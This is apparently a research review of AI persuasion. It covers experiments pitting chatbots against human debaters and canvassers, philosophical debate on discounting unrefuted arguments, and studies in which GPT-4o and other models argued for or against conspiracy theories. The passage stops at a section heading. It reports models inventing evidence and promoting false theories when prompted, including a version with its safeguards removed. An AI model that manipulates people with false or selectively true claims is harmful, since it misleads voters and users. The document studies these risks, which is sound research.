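Although the researchers told all the models to stick to the facts, those that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, in every country and with every model family the team compared. A campaign can therefore mislead voters through a chatbot without anyone intending it.

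### AI against the best human persuaders

Persuasive AI would be less of a concern if skilled human advocates could answer it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with five classes of human persuader in text conversations about ten British policy questions. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

| Persuaders | Who they were | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
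|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
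| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters voted on which issues everyone would argue, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, separate estimates for each person put the best human's effect at 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI. Among participants who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different classes of human persuader.

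The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI, read its prompt and see how far they had moved the other person in each of their earlier conversations. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

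The table understates the coaching's small benefit, because the 4.6-point gap compares the debaters with AI's average over three experiments, while the 4.1-point gap comes from the coached debaters' own experiment. The gap narrowed from 6.0 points in the debaters' first experiment to 4.1.

Participants can change a rating without giving anything up, so the team also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £820,000 for the charity over seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's advantage therefore carried over from stated opinions to real money, although people can easily give away a pound they have just received, and typing to strangers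 may not suit canvassers who usually fundraise in person.

### Tracing the lead to claim density

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this difference in output explained the AI's lead, and tested this in several steps.

The researchers first made a constrained version of the AI wait about as long as a debater before replying and write messages of about the same length. Because models follow word limits only loosely, the researchers adjusted the target each day to offset earlier messages that had run too long or too short. This version did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. The unconstrained AI kept its 4.1-point lead in the same experiment. Because a computer assigned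 participants to persuaders at random, this is good evidence that length and speed together produced the lead.

Participants rated the constrained AI's arguments about 12 points weaker than the unconstrained AI's on a 100-point scale, and said they had learned about 12 points less. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood by the constrained AI, which seemed more human to them, were only 6 or 7 points lower. The number of claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12.

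The researchers then compared all 13 human and AI conditions from the first two experiments, plotting each one's persuasive effect against its average number of claims on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. A straight line through the 13 points accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions (R² = 0.89), or 75% when the researchers counted only accurate claims. In a final analysis of individual conversations, they detected no difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders after adjusting for the number of claims.

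They conclude that AI is more persuasive largely because it makes more claims, whether or not the claims are accurate. The evidence that the number of claims matters is stronger than the evidence that their accuracy doesn't.

The correlation describes averages over hundreds of conversations, so it does not mean that claims explain 89% of why any one person changed their mind. The researchers also did not assign each condition a number of claims, and a persuader who knows a subject well will probably make more claims but also choose better ones, explain them more clearly and answer objections more directly. The test of the constraint was a true experiment, but the constraint reduced length, speed and detail at once. Slower replies also gave people more time to think of objections.

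The number of claims alone does not easily explain how persuasive the coached debaters were. Their 54% increase came to about 1.6 claims per conversation, which implies a rise from roughly 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something besides the number of claims helped them.

The gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is even less certain. With only 13 data points, the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.36 to 0.92 for the true value behind an R² of 0.75. The gap is somewhat more certain than that range implies, because both figures come from the same conversations. But classifying claims as accurate or inaccurate introduces errors that counting them does not, and those errors alone would weaken the second correlation. The experiment seems to have found no sign that accuracy helps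 a persuader, which is worrying even though it doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant.

If the number of claims does matter, there are several possible reasons, which Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't separate. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. That would not be a response to evidence, unlike being convinced by the one relevant fact in a list of 37.

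### Results from other laboratories

Two other research groups have results that bear on the claim-density explanation, and they point in different directions.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 try to persuade about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on politics in schools. One group read a single generic message, and a second read one tailored to their background and politics. A third had a six-turn argument with the model. A fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model drew out people's own reasons for changing their view and offered no new information. Most versions moved people between 2.5 and 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

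In *Levers*, by contrast, talking with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. Claim density may explain why the two studies differ. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in all their conditions, so their conversations may have added back-and-forth without adding much material. The motivational interviews, which added no information, were often the least persuasive. This explanation is a guess, since Argyle and colleagues did not report claim counts, but it fits both sets of results.

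The second group's findings are harder to fit. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the fact-heavy prompt from *Levers* on seven newer models with 19,145 Americans. The topics were the minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants. Overall, the prompt gave no advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. GPT-5 raised the share of people taking its side by 20 percentage points with the plain instruction, but by only 11 with the fact-heavy prompt. GPT-4.1 also did worse with the fact-heavy prompt. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it, but the differences were small next to their margins of error.

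Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Urging people to take a concrete action had the strongest association with persuasion, while citing sources and numbers had none. The ratings measured how prominent evidence was in a conversation, not how many claims it contained. And a chatbot may suggest calling a state representative because the person already seems convinced. Still, results from two issues and seven models are enough to show that asking a model for more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive.

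They also caution that forbidding a model to use facts may make it a worse conversationalist in general, so a drop in persuasion in the no-facts experiments doesn't necessarily mean that facts had persuaded people. The same doubt applies to the No Facts arm of *Just the Facts*.

### What the worry amounts to, and the replies

If the findings on volume hold for most models and issues, a government or company could rent or download a model that promotes its position in text more persuasively than any human it could hire. Human opponents could not match it. People in these experiments seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. Even if both sides had the best systems, the companies that built them could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, a danger that Hackenburg and colleagues raise.

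Optimists can point out that we would want people to respond to facts. In *Levers*, evidence worked better than identity, stories or flattery, although many political psychologists had expected voters to dismiss unwelcome evidence and respond to those techniques. One referee of the *Nature* study thought that a polite and mostly accurate chatbot might be mildly reassuring, given what people hear from cable news, social media and relatives.

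That is a fair reply to the view that AI persuades by hypnotic charm. It is a weaker reply to the worry that AI persuades by making many claims, because the most persuasive settings in *Levers* also made the evidence less accurate. A model can also palter, or mislead people with true statements. When arguing one side of a housing policy, it could make 25 true claims and leave out the five that matter most.

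Human advocacy misleads people too, so AI persuasion should be compared with whatever it would replace. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models in the expert study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. A voter who swaps a dishonest leaflet for one of the accurate models is better off. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one. This reply supports rules about accuracy more than it supports leaving AI persuasion unregulated, because whether the voter benefits depends on which model they get.

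Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, reviewed *Levers* and the *Nature* study and concluded that AI persuades effectively, "although not extraordinarily". Chen and colleagues compared chatbots directly with campaign material. On immigration, the chatbots increased support by 20 percentage points, and a video of a human advocate increased it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation ran to seven turns, so the chatbots had more time to persuade people. Most of the effect in the expert study had faded when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later.

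The best reply is that these participants had signed up for paid surveys, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes debating policy with a machine meant to change their mind. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, since the long, dense conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to get anyone to have. A campaign may also gain more by reaching many people with a mediocre message than a few with an excellent one.

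It is uncertain how much the difficulty of getting people to talk to a persuasive chatbot limits its influence. Participants in *Levers* could collect their fee after two turns, but they stayed for an average of seven. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week without being paid, sometimes about politics. A campaign would struggle to get those people to open its own chatbot, but the company that runs the one they already use could make it argue for one side by changing a prompt that users never see.

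## The case for discounting arguments one cannot refute

People who can't check a chatbot's claims during a conversation can still decide beforehand how far they will let an argument move them. Scott Alexander thinks that in some subjects people shouldn't let arguments move them at all. He wrote *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* before chatbots could argue, and reposted it in 2019, so his examples are books and clever people. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" for the state of someone who has failed so often that they stop trying. Alexander recommends something like it for judging arguments.

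### Convinced by everyone in turn

A friend complained to Alexander that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought that if someone shows you a valid argument, you should accept its conclusion even if you dislike it. Alexander agreed for a few hours, then decided this would be a terrible idea.

He was thinking of the pseudohistory he had read when he was young, especially Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rearranges the chronology of the ancient Near East. The book seemed so obviously correct that he hardly bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the replies to them, for several more rounds.

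Reading other cranks finally changed Alexander's mind. One explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, another as a memory of a change in the Earth's orbit, and others proposed a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each case seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be right. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years studying it, so he chose to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now gives him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind.

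Alexander thinks most people should treat most arguments this way. He believes he could out-argue the average uneducated person on almost any topic, and that politicians, crooked businessmen and smooth-talking romantic partners could do the same. A person who accepted every conclusion they couldn't refute would end up believing whatever the best talker they had met wanted them to believe. Refusing all beliefs that sound "weird" is a crude defence, but he thinks it is correct.

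Very clever people also discount arguments they cannot refute, on certain subjects. Alexander has never heard a coherent objection to the simulation argument, which concludes that we may well be living in a computer simulation, but he has never met anyone who fully lives by it. His best example of the habit is doctors, who ignore exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, until reviewers have sifted them. He puts terrorists at the other extreme. One study found them to be disproportionately well off and educated, with many engineers among them. He suggests that a bright engineer may never have met an argument above his skill level, and so takes a good argument for terrorism at face value. This explanation is a guess, and there are several other possible ones, but his case doesn't depend on it.

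Alexander admits that the habit has a drawback. People who never develop it are more likely to become terrorists, Velikovskians or homeopaths, but only they can notice that something basic and unquestioned is wrong and make the idea familiar enough for everyone else to consider. He is glad that such people exist, but also that most people aren't like them. If everyone followed his advice, society would be hard to deceive but very slow to correct any mistake that its experts shared.

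### The argument in steps

Alexander's reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. In some subjects, false arguments seem as convincing to me as true ones.
2. In those subjects, the fact that an argument convinces me is therefore no evidence that its conclusion is true.
3. I should change my beliefs only in response to evidence.
4. So in those subjects, when I meet an argument that I can't answer, I should keep the belief I already had.

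He adds, as a separate claim about people in general, that for most of them most subjects are like this.

The rival accounts of the Flood show that false arguments often convince him, since at most one of the accounts could be correct. They don't quite establish that true and false arguments convince him equally. If true arguments convinced him every time and false ones only most of the time, his being convinced would still be some evidence that an argument was true. His test was also hard, because he was reading the most gifted writers in a genre that exists to make wrong ideas sound right.

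If false arguments are as convincing as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true. This inference is sound, but it considers only how convincing the argument feels. Arguments also contain claims about documents, dates and measurements. A reader who looks up one of those claims and finds it accurate has learned something that doesn't depend on how persuasive the writer was. The inference also doesn't support Alexander's resolve not to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. A listener who disregards an argument should give its conclusion the same probability as before, which was presumably above zero.

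The advice to keep the old belief is the weakest part of the case, because it depends on where that belief came from. Suppose a man came to believe in chemtrails after watching an hour of videos whose claims he couldn't answer. If finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it's true in this subject, then his being convinced by the videos was no evidence either, and he should go back to whatever he thought before he saw them. Alexander avoids this problem because he falls back on the professors rather than on an old opinion of his own about the Bronze Age. He therefore needs a reason to trust professors that is better than an argument he found convincing.

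### Knowing that an argument is misleading

Philosophers have defended a similar refusal on different grounds. Jeremy Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) begins with a lecture in which the philosopher Richard Swinburne argued that homosexual acts are morally wrong. Swinburne's defenders complained that his critics took offence without answering his arguments. Fantl thinks people often have no obligation to answer such arguments, or even to listen to them.

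Fantl defines open-mindedness more strictly than most people would. You are open-minded about an argument only if you are willing to lose some confidence in your own view when you have spent significant time on the argument, find each step compelling and can't expose a flaw. An argument that meets these three conditions for someone is "apparently flawless" to that person, which is close to what this report calls an unrefuted argument. Fantl argues that you can sometimes know such an argument is misleading because you know its conclusion is false. In that case, he concludes, you shouldn't be willing to let it lower your confidence, so you shouldn't be open-minded about it.

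The claim about knowledge is uncontroversial in easy cases. A schoolchild who can't find the illegal step in a trick proof that 1 equals 0 still knows that 1 doesn't equal 0. People who can't answer ancient paradoxes that seem to rule out motion still know that things move. Fantl extends this to disputed questions in politics, religion and science. He argues that people often have very strong support for their views, and that finding an opposing argument apparently flawless is rather weak evidence against those views.

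It is weakest, he adds, when the person would probably have failed to spot a flaw anyway. Someone who has never studied statistics learns little from being unable to fault a statistical argument, since they probably couldn't fault a bad one either. In one of his examples, a person who dismisses psychic powers encounters pooled analyses of controlled experiments that seem to demonstrate them. Even if they can't follow the technical dispute, they can still know that psychic powers don't exist, provided they have a good grasp of the basis for their own belief. A statistician who can't find the flaw has more reason to worry than an amateur does.

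An amateur who finds no flaw in an argument has less reason to lose confidence in their own view than a statistician who finds none. That sounds perverse, since the amateur knows less, but the amateur has learned only that an amateur couldn't find a flaw. Learning that experts couldn't find one either would be new and much stronger evidence.

Fantl's argument therefore holds despite its oddest consequence, but it helps fewer people than Alexander's because it works only for those who already know the answer. The chemtrails participant started out unsure, so Fantl's argument gives that person no reason to resist GPT-4o. Alexander's argument does, since people can be unable to judge a subject whether or not they have a view about it. Many of the people most exposed to AI persuasion are also undecided, for example about a ballot measure or a new vaccine, and they know nothing that conflicts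 with what the model tells them.

### The dogmatism paradox

Fantl's reasoning resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke devised and Gilbert Harman published in 1973. If you know that the library is open on Sundays, then any evidence that it is closed on Sundays is misleading, because it supports something false. You can work this out, so you know that all such evidence is misleading, and you should disregard evidence that you know to be misleading. It seems to follow that once you know something, you may ignore anything you are told against it. Nearly everyone finds that conclusion absurd, but it is hard to say which step is wrong.

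Harman's own answer is that new evidence can change what you know. When a friend tells you that the library has cut its hours, you may stop knowing that it is open on Sundays, and then you no longer know that your friend's remark is misleading. Some philosophers who developed this reply use the term "junk knowledge" for your earlier knowledge that any contrary evidence you met would be misleading. You could never use it, because meeting such evidence would destroy it.

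Harman's reply explains why you can't brush aside evidence in front of you, but it deals less well with evidence you haven't met yet. While you still know that the library is open, you could apparently decide never to ask anyone about its hours. Likewise, someone sure that a debunking chatbot would only mislead them could decide never to open it, or resolve in advance to ignore what it writes. Kripke was interested in resolutions of this kind, so Harman's reply doesn't resolve the part of the paradox that matters most for Alexander's advice.

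Other philosophers deny that ordinary knowledge is strong enough to support the argument's first step. Your visit last month may be enough for you to know that the library opens on Sundays, but not enough for you to know that a notice on its door tomorrow saying otherwise would be mistaken. Another reply is that nobody can act on what they know as distinct from what they think they know. People know that they are sometimes wrong when they think they know something, so they have a reason to look at contrary evidence even when they turn out to be right.

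Fantl accepts a limited form of the conclusion the others are trying to avoid. He agrees with Harman that an apparently flawless argument sometimes destroys knowledge. But when it doesn't, he thinks you should disregard the argument, and that doing so only looks dogmatic. He is surely right about the proof that 1 equals 0, so disregarding an argument in this way is sometimes reasonable, and the dispute is over how many beliefs are secure enough to justify it. Harman's reply seems the better guide for beliefs about library hours, candidates' records or the causes of trails behind aircraft. Most people have only modest support for those beliefs, and one good piece of contrary evidence should unsettle it.

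### When persuasive arguments stop being a sign of good ones

Philosophers distinguish two ways a belief can lose its justification. You see a wall that looks red and believe it is red. If the owner tells you the wall is white, you have evidence that your belief is false. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, its look is no longer a good reason to think it is red, but you have no evidence that it isn't, since red walls also look red under red lamps. The second case is undercutting defeat, in which a belief loses its justification because its basis turns out to be unreliable.

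Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that AI could do to persuasive arguments what the lamp does to the wall. McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, a commentary on the paper, sets out how the reasoning goes. In outline:

1. Within our lifetimes, AI will become far more persuasive than people are.
2. Such AI will probably not be reliably truthful.
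3. A large share of the persuasive arguments in circulation will then be bad ones, either because their conclusions are false or because they give no good reason to believe them.
4. Once that happens, the fact that an argument is persuasive no longer indicates that it is good.
5. People who believe something because an argument persuaded them then have an undercutting defeater for that belief, and don't have knowledge even if the belief is true.

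Deller compares this to a problem jewellers faced. They used to identify diamonds by how well a stone conducts heat, but the test became unreliable in the 1990s, when manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, which also passes it. Deller's worry is more specific than the ancient sceptical thought that any argument might be wrong, because the heat test becomes unreliable only when fakes are common.

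#### How persuasive must AI be?

The forecast that AI will be far more persuasive than people is the easiest part to doubt. In an earlier article, *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna argues that there may be limits to how persuadable people are, because they have evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. Advertising and propaganda mostly have small effects. McKenna also relied on studies in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 were about as persuasive as people, but newer experiments have superseded that evidence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison, AI was clearly more persuasive than even champion debaters, though by much less than Deller predicts.

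McKenna thinks that Deller doesn't need the forecast. Thermal testing failed because moissanite was so common, and it made no difference how comfortably each stone passed. Similarly, AI arguments only have to be about as persuasive as good human ones, provided that there are enough of them. Writing one takes almost no effort. People with opposed commitments will all use AI to argue their side, so readers will face far more arguments than anyone could examine, for conclusions that can't all be true. The debating experiment supports this on a small scale, since the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed.

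#### Why would it not be truthful?

Deller's argument is about how models are trained, and it doesn't assume that AI companies have bad intentions. Developers can easily find out whether a text persuaded someone by asking them, but finding out whether it was true requires knowledge that developers often lack, and will lack more often as models take on harder subjects. The reward model in *Levers* could learn from a record of which conversations had changed minds, but there is no similarly simple record of which political conclusions are correct.

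Deller's argument is convincing for politics and ethics, where people disagree about what would count as the right answer. It is much less convincing where there are facts to check. Most claims were accurate even in the most persuasive settings in *Levers*, as were nearly all of those checked in the 2024 debunking study. So Deller's argument should give people more reason to discount arguments they cannot refute in politics and ethics than on factual questions.

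#### Does a contaminated supply defeat every belief?

McKenna objects that if a flood of incompatible arguments is enough for undercutting defeat, human arguments may already be defeated too. Intellectuals argue persuasively for contradictory conclusions, so many of their arguments must be bad, yet few people would say we can't learn anything from a philosopher or an economist. McKenna thinks Deller's best answer is that human arguments are scarce, because people write them slowly and with effort.

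Scarcity alone doesn't seem to make human arguments more trustworthy. Failing to refute an argument is weak evidence for it when a large proportion of the arguments one can't refute are bad, and ten thousand human arguments could contain the same proportion of bad ones as ten million written by AI. Scarcity matters because it leaves time for scrutiny. When a few hundred people write about a question, critics can read most of what they produce, and readers can learn which authors and journals have been careful. If arguments arrive faster than anyone can examine them, most of the arguments people read won't have been checked in this way.

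A reader also needs good grounds for thinking that a particular source of arguments is unreliable. *Defeater Goes External*, a paper on the general theory of defeat, argues that merely suspecting a problem can't remove a belief's justification, because the grounds for suspecting the problem must be at least as strong as the grounds for the belief. Having heard that AI can be persuasive doesn't meet that standard, but knowing that a campaign prompted the chatbot one is talking to probably does.

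People can also regain justification for a belief. Just as a jeweller who can no longer rely on a heat test can test how the stone conducts electricity, a reader who can no longer rely on being persuaded can look up a source or ask someone whose record they know. Deller has shown how people could lose the right to believe something merely because an argument persuaded them. That would be a serious loss for anyone who settles political questions by reading, but they would not have to give up every belief that began with an argument.

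Deller isn't reassured by the possibility that people will become more suspicious. According to McKenna, Deller replies that suspicious people will either still accept AI arguments, so the problem remains, or become so wary that they reject good arguments along with bad ones. Alexander recommends something very close to the second outcome and calls the habit a "social safety valve", whereas Deller counts it as a loss.

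### The conspiracy believer who takes the advice

Someone who is 80% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft might also follow this policy. If they talked to a debunking chatbot and couldn't answer it, they would remember that you can prove anything with arguments and stay 80% sure. They would miss an improvement that most participants in *Just the Facts* got, because they would be dismissing the facts and evidence to which Boissin and colleagues attribute the success of AI debunking.

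Alexander's advice to trust the professors would help if the believer followed it, but a theory about a government plot usually includes an explanation for why the experts deny it. Alexander acknowledges part of this problem when he notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Someone who rejects weird ideas, and whose friends all believe in chemtrails, would end up rejecting atmospheric science.

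Fantl can reply that the believer has misapplied the principle. Nobody can know something false, so a person who is wrong about chemtrails doesn't know that the chatbot's argument is misleading and isn't entitled to dismiss it. This is a fair defence of the principle, but the principle is still little use as advice, because a mistaken believer feels just as sure as someone who does know, and both will think they are entitled to dismiss the argument.

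The policy thus protects whatever a person believes when they adopt it. It serves someone who adopts it at twenty with mostly sensible opinions, but not a chemtrails believer who adopts it while losing an argument, which is when people are most tempted to do so. Deller warns that persuasive AI may also encourage motivated reasoning, the habit of judging arguments by whether one likes their conclusions. A believer could accept the arguments of a chatbot that supports the chemtrails theory and apply the policy only to one that disputes it.

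The best defence of the policy is to insist that believers also apply it to whatever videos first convinced them. Consistent use would lower their belief toward its level before the videos, possibly by more than the debunking conversation would have. Very few people remember their past beliefs well enough to do this, but the requirement still distinguishes people who use the policy honestly from those who use it as an excuse.

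### Keeping it to subjects where one's judgement is weak

Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He needs some limit like this, because he has to use his own judgement to decide that archaeologists deserve more trust than Velikovsky.

Deciding where the limit falls also takes judgement, and people who know least about a subject may be badly placed to notice how little they know. The chemtrails believer may have spent years reading about aircraft and feel like an expert, and may also regard official science as the notoriously deceptive field. Telling them to distrust their own judgement only where it is weak won't help if they don't think it is weak here.

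Alexander's experience with the cranks suggests a better test, which doesn't depend on how expert anyone feels. A person reads strong cases for several conclusions that can't all be true. If each case convinces them in turn, their sense of being convinced isn't tracking the truth in that subject, and they can discover this without knowing which case is right. Alexander needed a shelf of books for this, but a chatbot can now write the opposing cases in a few minutes. The chemtrails participant who went to 99 and then to 10 in effect failed this test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a model might argue one side poorly, by accident or because of its prompt.

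### Whether the policy depends on truth having no advantage

The strict form of Alexander's policy, in which an unanswerable argument counts for nothing, requires that true and false arguments be equally convincing. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the chemtrails paper, tested whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth, which was still unclear at the time. If true arguments persuade even slightly better, an argument you can't refute deserves some weight. How much depends on the size of the advantage and on who chose which side to argue.

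However, an average over thousands of people wouldn't quite settle the matter for any one of them, because Alexander's claim is about a particular person in a particular subject. True arguments might be more persuasive than false ones to readers who know some chemistry, but not to readers who don't. Readers who don't know any would then be right to keep ignoring arguments that more knowledgeable readers should take seriously.

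Fantl needs a much weaker assumption. His amateur can dismiss an argument if it would be unsurprising for a misleading one to look flawless to them, which could be so even if true arguments looked flawless more often. A large truth advantage would still weaken his case, because it would make it more surprising for a false argument to look flawless. Deller's argument could also survive a truth advantage, since most persuasive arguments can be bad because people have produced so many more bad ones. If true arguments persuaded twice as often as false ones, but AI systems wrote ten false ones for every true one, five out of six arguments that persuaded someone would still be false.

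## Whether AI persuades better when it argues for the truth

The strict form of Alexander's policy depends on AI having no truth advantage, meaning that it is no more persuasive when it argues for something true than for something false. If the advantage is large, optimists can expect true beliefs to spread even if people use AI to promote true and false ones equally often. If there is none, people will end up believing whatever whoever writes the prompt wants them to, which is what those who want defences fear.

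*Levers* found that inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. That finding concerns single claims, so it doesn't settle whether AI persuades better when it argues for a true conclusion. A model can support a true conclusion with an invented statistic, or a false one with accurate facts.

### Both sides of a conspiracy theory

The chemtrails study by Costello and colleagues directly compared AI persuasion toward true and false conclusions. A language model first checked that participants' answers showed uncertainty about the theory they had named. The researchers then kept only people whose first rating fell between 25 and 75. About half of them talked with a model that argued against the theory, and the rest talked with one that argued for it, which the researchers call "bunking".

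Starting with unsure people keeps the comparison fair. Committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their opinion of one theory, so if a model moved sceptics less than believers, the reason could be that sceptics are harder to persuade.

The first three experiments had 2,724 participants and all used GPT-4o. The first used a version that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove nearly all the safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the prompt allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The third also used the standard version, but the prompt told it to argue only with accurate information. A separate model with web access then checked the main factual claims, about 12 or 13 per conversation.

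| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief after bunking (points) | Fall in belief after debunking (points) | False claims when bunking | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o raised belief (bunking) about as much as it lowered it (debunking). Bunking had the larger effect by 1.5 points in the first experiment and debunking by 1.0 point in the second, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The experiments could still have missed a small advantage for the truth. In the second, the plausible range runs from 3.6 points in favour of debunking to 1.7 points in favour of bunking.

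Even with OpenAI's safeguards, the standard model tried to persuade people of the conspiracy theory in 97% of bunking conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards.

The standard model's bunking arguments contained about five times the share of false claims that its debunking arguments did, yet they changed people's beliefs about as much. Whatever ability people have to notice bad evidence didn't protect them. In the first experiment, bunking also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned, and debunking lowered it.

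These experiments use conspiracy theories to represent false claims, and the theories mostly suit that purpose. The fact-checking model rated 91% of the chosen theories false and only 2% true. But because almost none were true, the true side was nearly always the official account and the false side was nearly always a secret plot, which may be more interesting to hear about. The appeal of a good story could therefore have offset a general advantage for the truth. Participants had also picked theories that they found partly believable, so the experiments tested falsehoods that had already survived some scrutiny.

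### Large changes of mind, and better marks for the false side

In the first experiment, bunking and debunking had similar average effects, but the sizes of individual shifts differed. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Bunking produced more small shifts. Costello and colleagues take this to mean that bunking convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking convinced a smaller number to more or less give theirs up.

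This is the most hopeful result from the unconstrained models, but the scale may explain part of it. Participants started at an average of about 55, so probably more of them started above 60, where they could not rise by 40 points, than below 40, where they could not fall by 40. The researchers also examined the distribution only after seeing the data, so the result needs a new experiment designed to test it.

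Participants generally rated the conversations more favourably when the model argued for the false side. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of the bunking model's arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking model's. They also said the bunking model gave them more new information and was more collaborative, but they rated the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, slightly more after bunking. The standard model received much the same ratings, although in that case the difference in trust could have been due to chance.

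The researchers suggest that the bunking model got friendlier ratings because everyone had chosen a theory they half believed. It could encourage that belief, while the debunking model had to disagree with them. This may fully explain the ratings, but they still cast doubt on the view that people can judge an argument's quality even when they can't check its facts. Participants judged quality directly and preferred the arguments that contained more falsehoods. Alexander reported something similar about his own response to the cranks, although he claimed only that bad arguments seemed as good as sound ones.

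### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the prompt for both sides required the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Debunking worked about as well as before, which makes sense because nearly all of its claims had already been accurate. The effect of bunking fell by more than 60%.

The January 2026 version of the paper explains why the effect disappeared. In about 15% of bunking conversations, GPT-4o didn't argue for the conspiracy theory in its first substantive reply. Costello and colleagues read 60 such conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then drifted into arguing against it as it laid out accurate information. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, in effect debunking the theory for people who had been assigned to hear the case for it.

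Bunking was also weaker in the conversations where the model argued for the theory as instructed. The January version reports an average rise in belief of 4.8 points across all conversations. If 15% of them lowered belief by 14.4 points, the rest must have raised it by about 8 points. That is 4 points less than the standard model achieved when it was free to lie. The January version calls this a 67% reduction, but its own averages fit an effect that kept about 67% of its size. By this estimate, failures to argue for the theory and weaker arguments each account for about half of the total drop.

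The 8 points are also consistent with the researchers' fairest comparison, in which bunking moved people 3.2 points less than debunking. That comparison covers only theories that the model would argue both for and against. So the truth had an advantage when the model had to be accurate, but the advantage was modest after excluding the conversations in which the model changed sides.

The researchers recruited the three samples separately and did not randomly assign people to a prompt with or without the instruction, so differences between the samples could explain some of the change. These differences are unlikely to explain much of it, because debunking had nearly the same effect in all three samples. Within the third experiment, a computer randomly assigned people to the two sides.

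Telling GPT-4o to be accurate could work only because it could distinguish many true claims from false ones. With that instruction, the share of false claims in its bunking arguments fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Costello and colleagues conclude that the earlier falsehoods were mostly not honest mistakes, since the model could leave them out when told to. The instruction would help less on questions where a model's information is wrong or missing.

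It also protects people only if someone includes it, and a person running a disinformation campaign would leave it out. The researchers therefore present it as a demonstration that honesty can be built into a model's behaviour, not as a defence against determined misuse. A fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, shows that much depends on the company that makes the model. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok all promoted conspiracy theories effectively when the researchers asked them to. GPT-5.2 nearly always refused, and people who talked with it believed their theory less afterwards.

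In that experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking greatly improved what they wrote, while bunking made little difference. People may privately come to see a theory as more likely well before they will risk their reputation on it. If that holds outside an experiment, conspiracy beliefs created by AI would spread less easily than corrections. But participants risked nothing by writing a mock post, and the study recruited people who were unsure about their theory, not those who spread conspiracy theories most actively.

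### Misleading people with true statements

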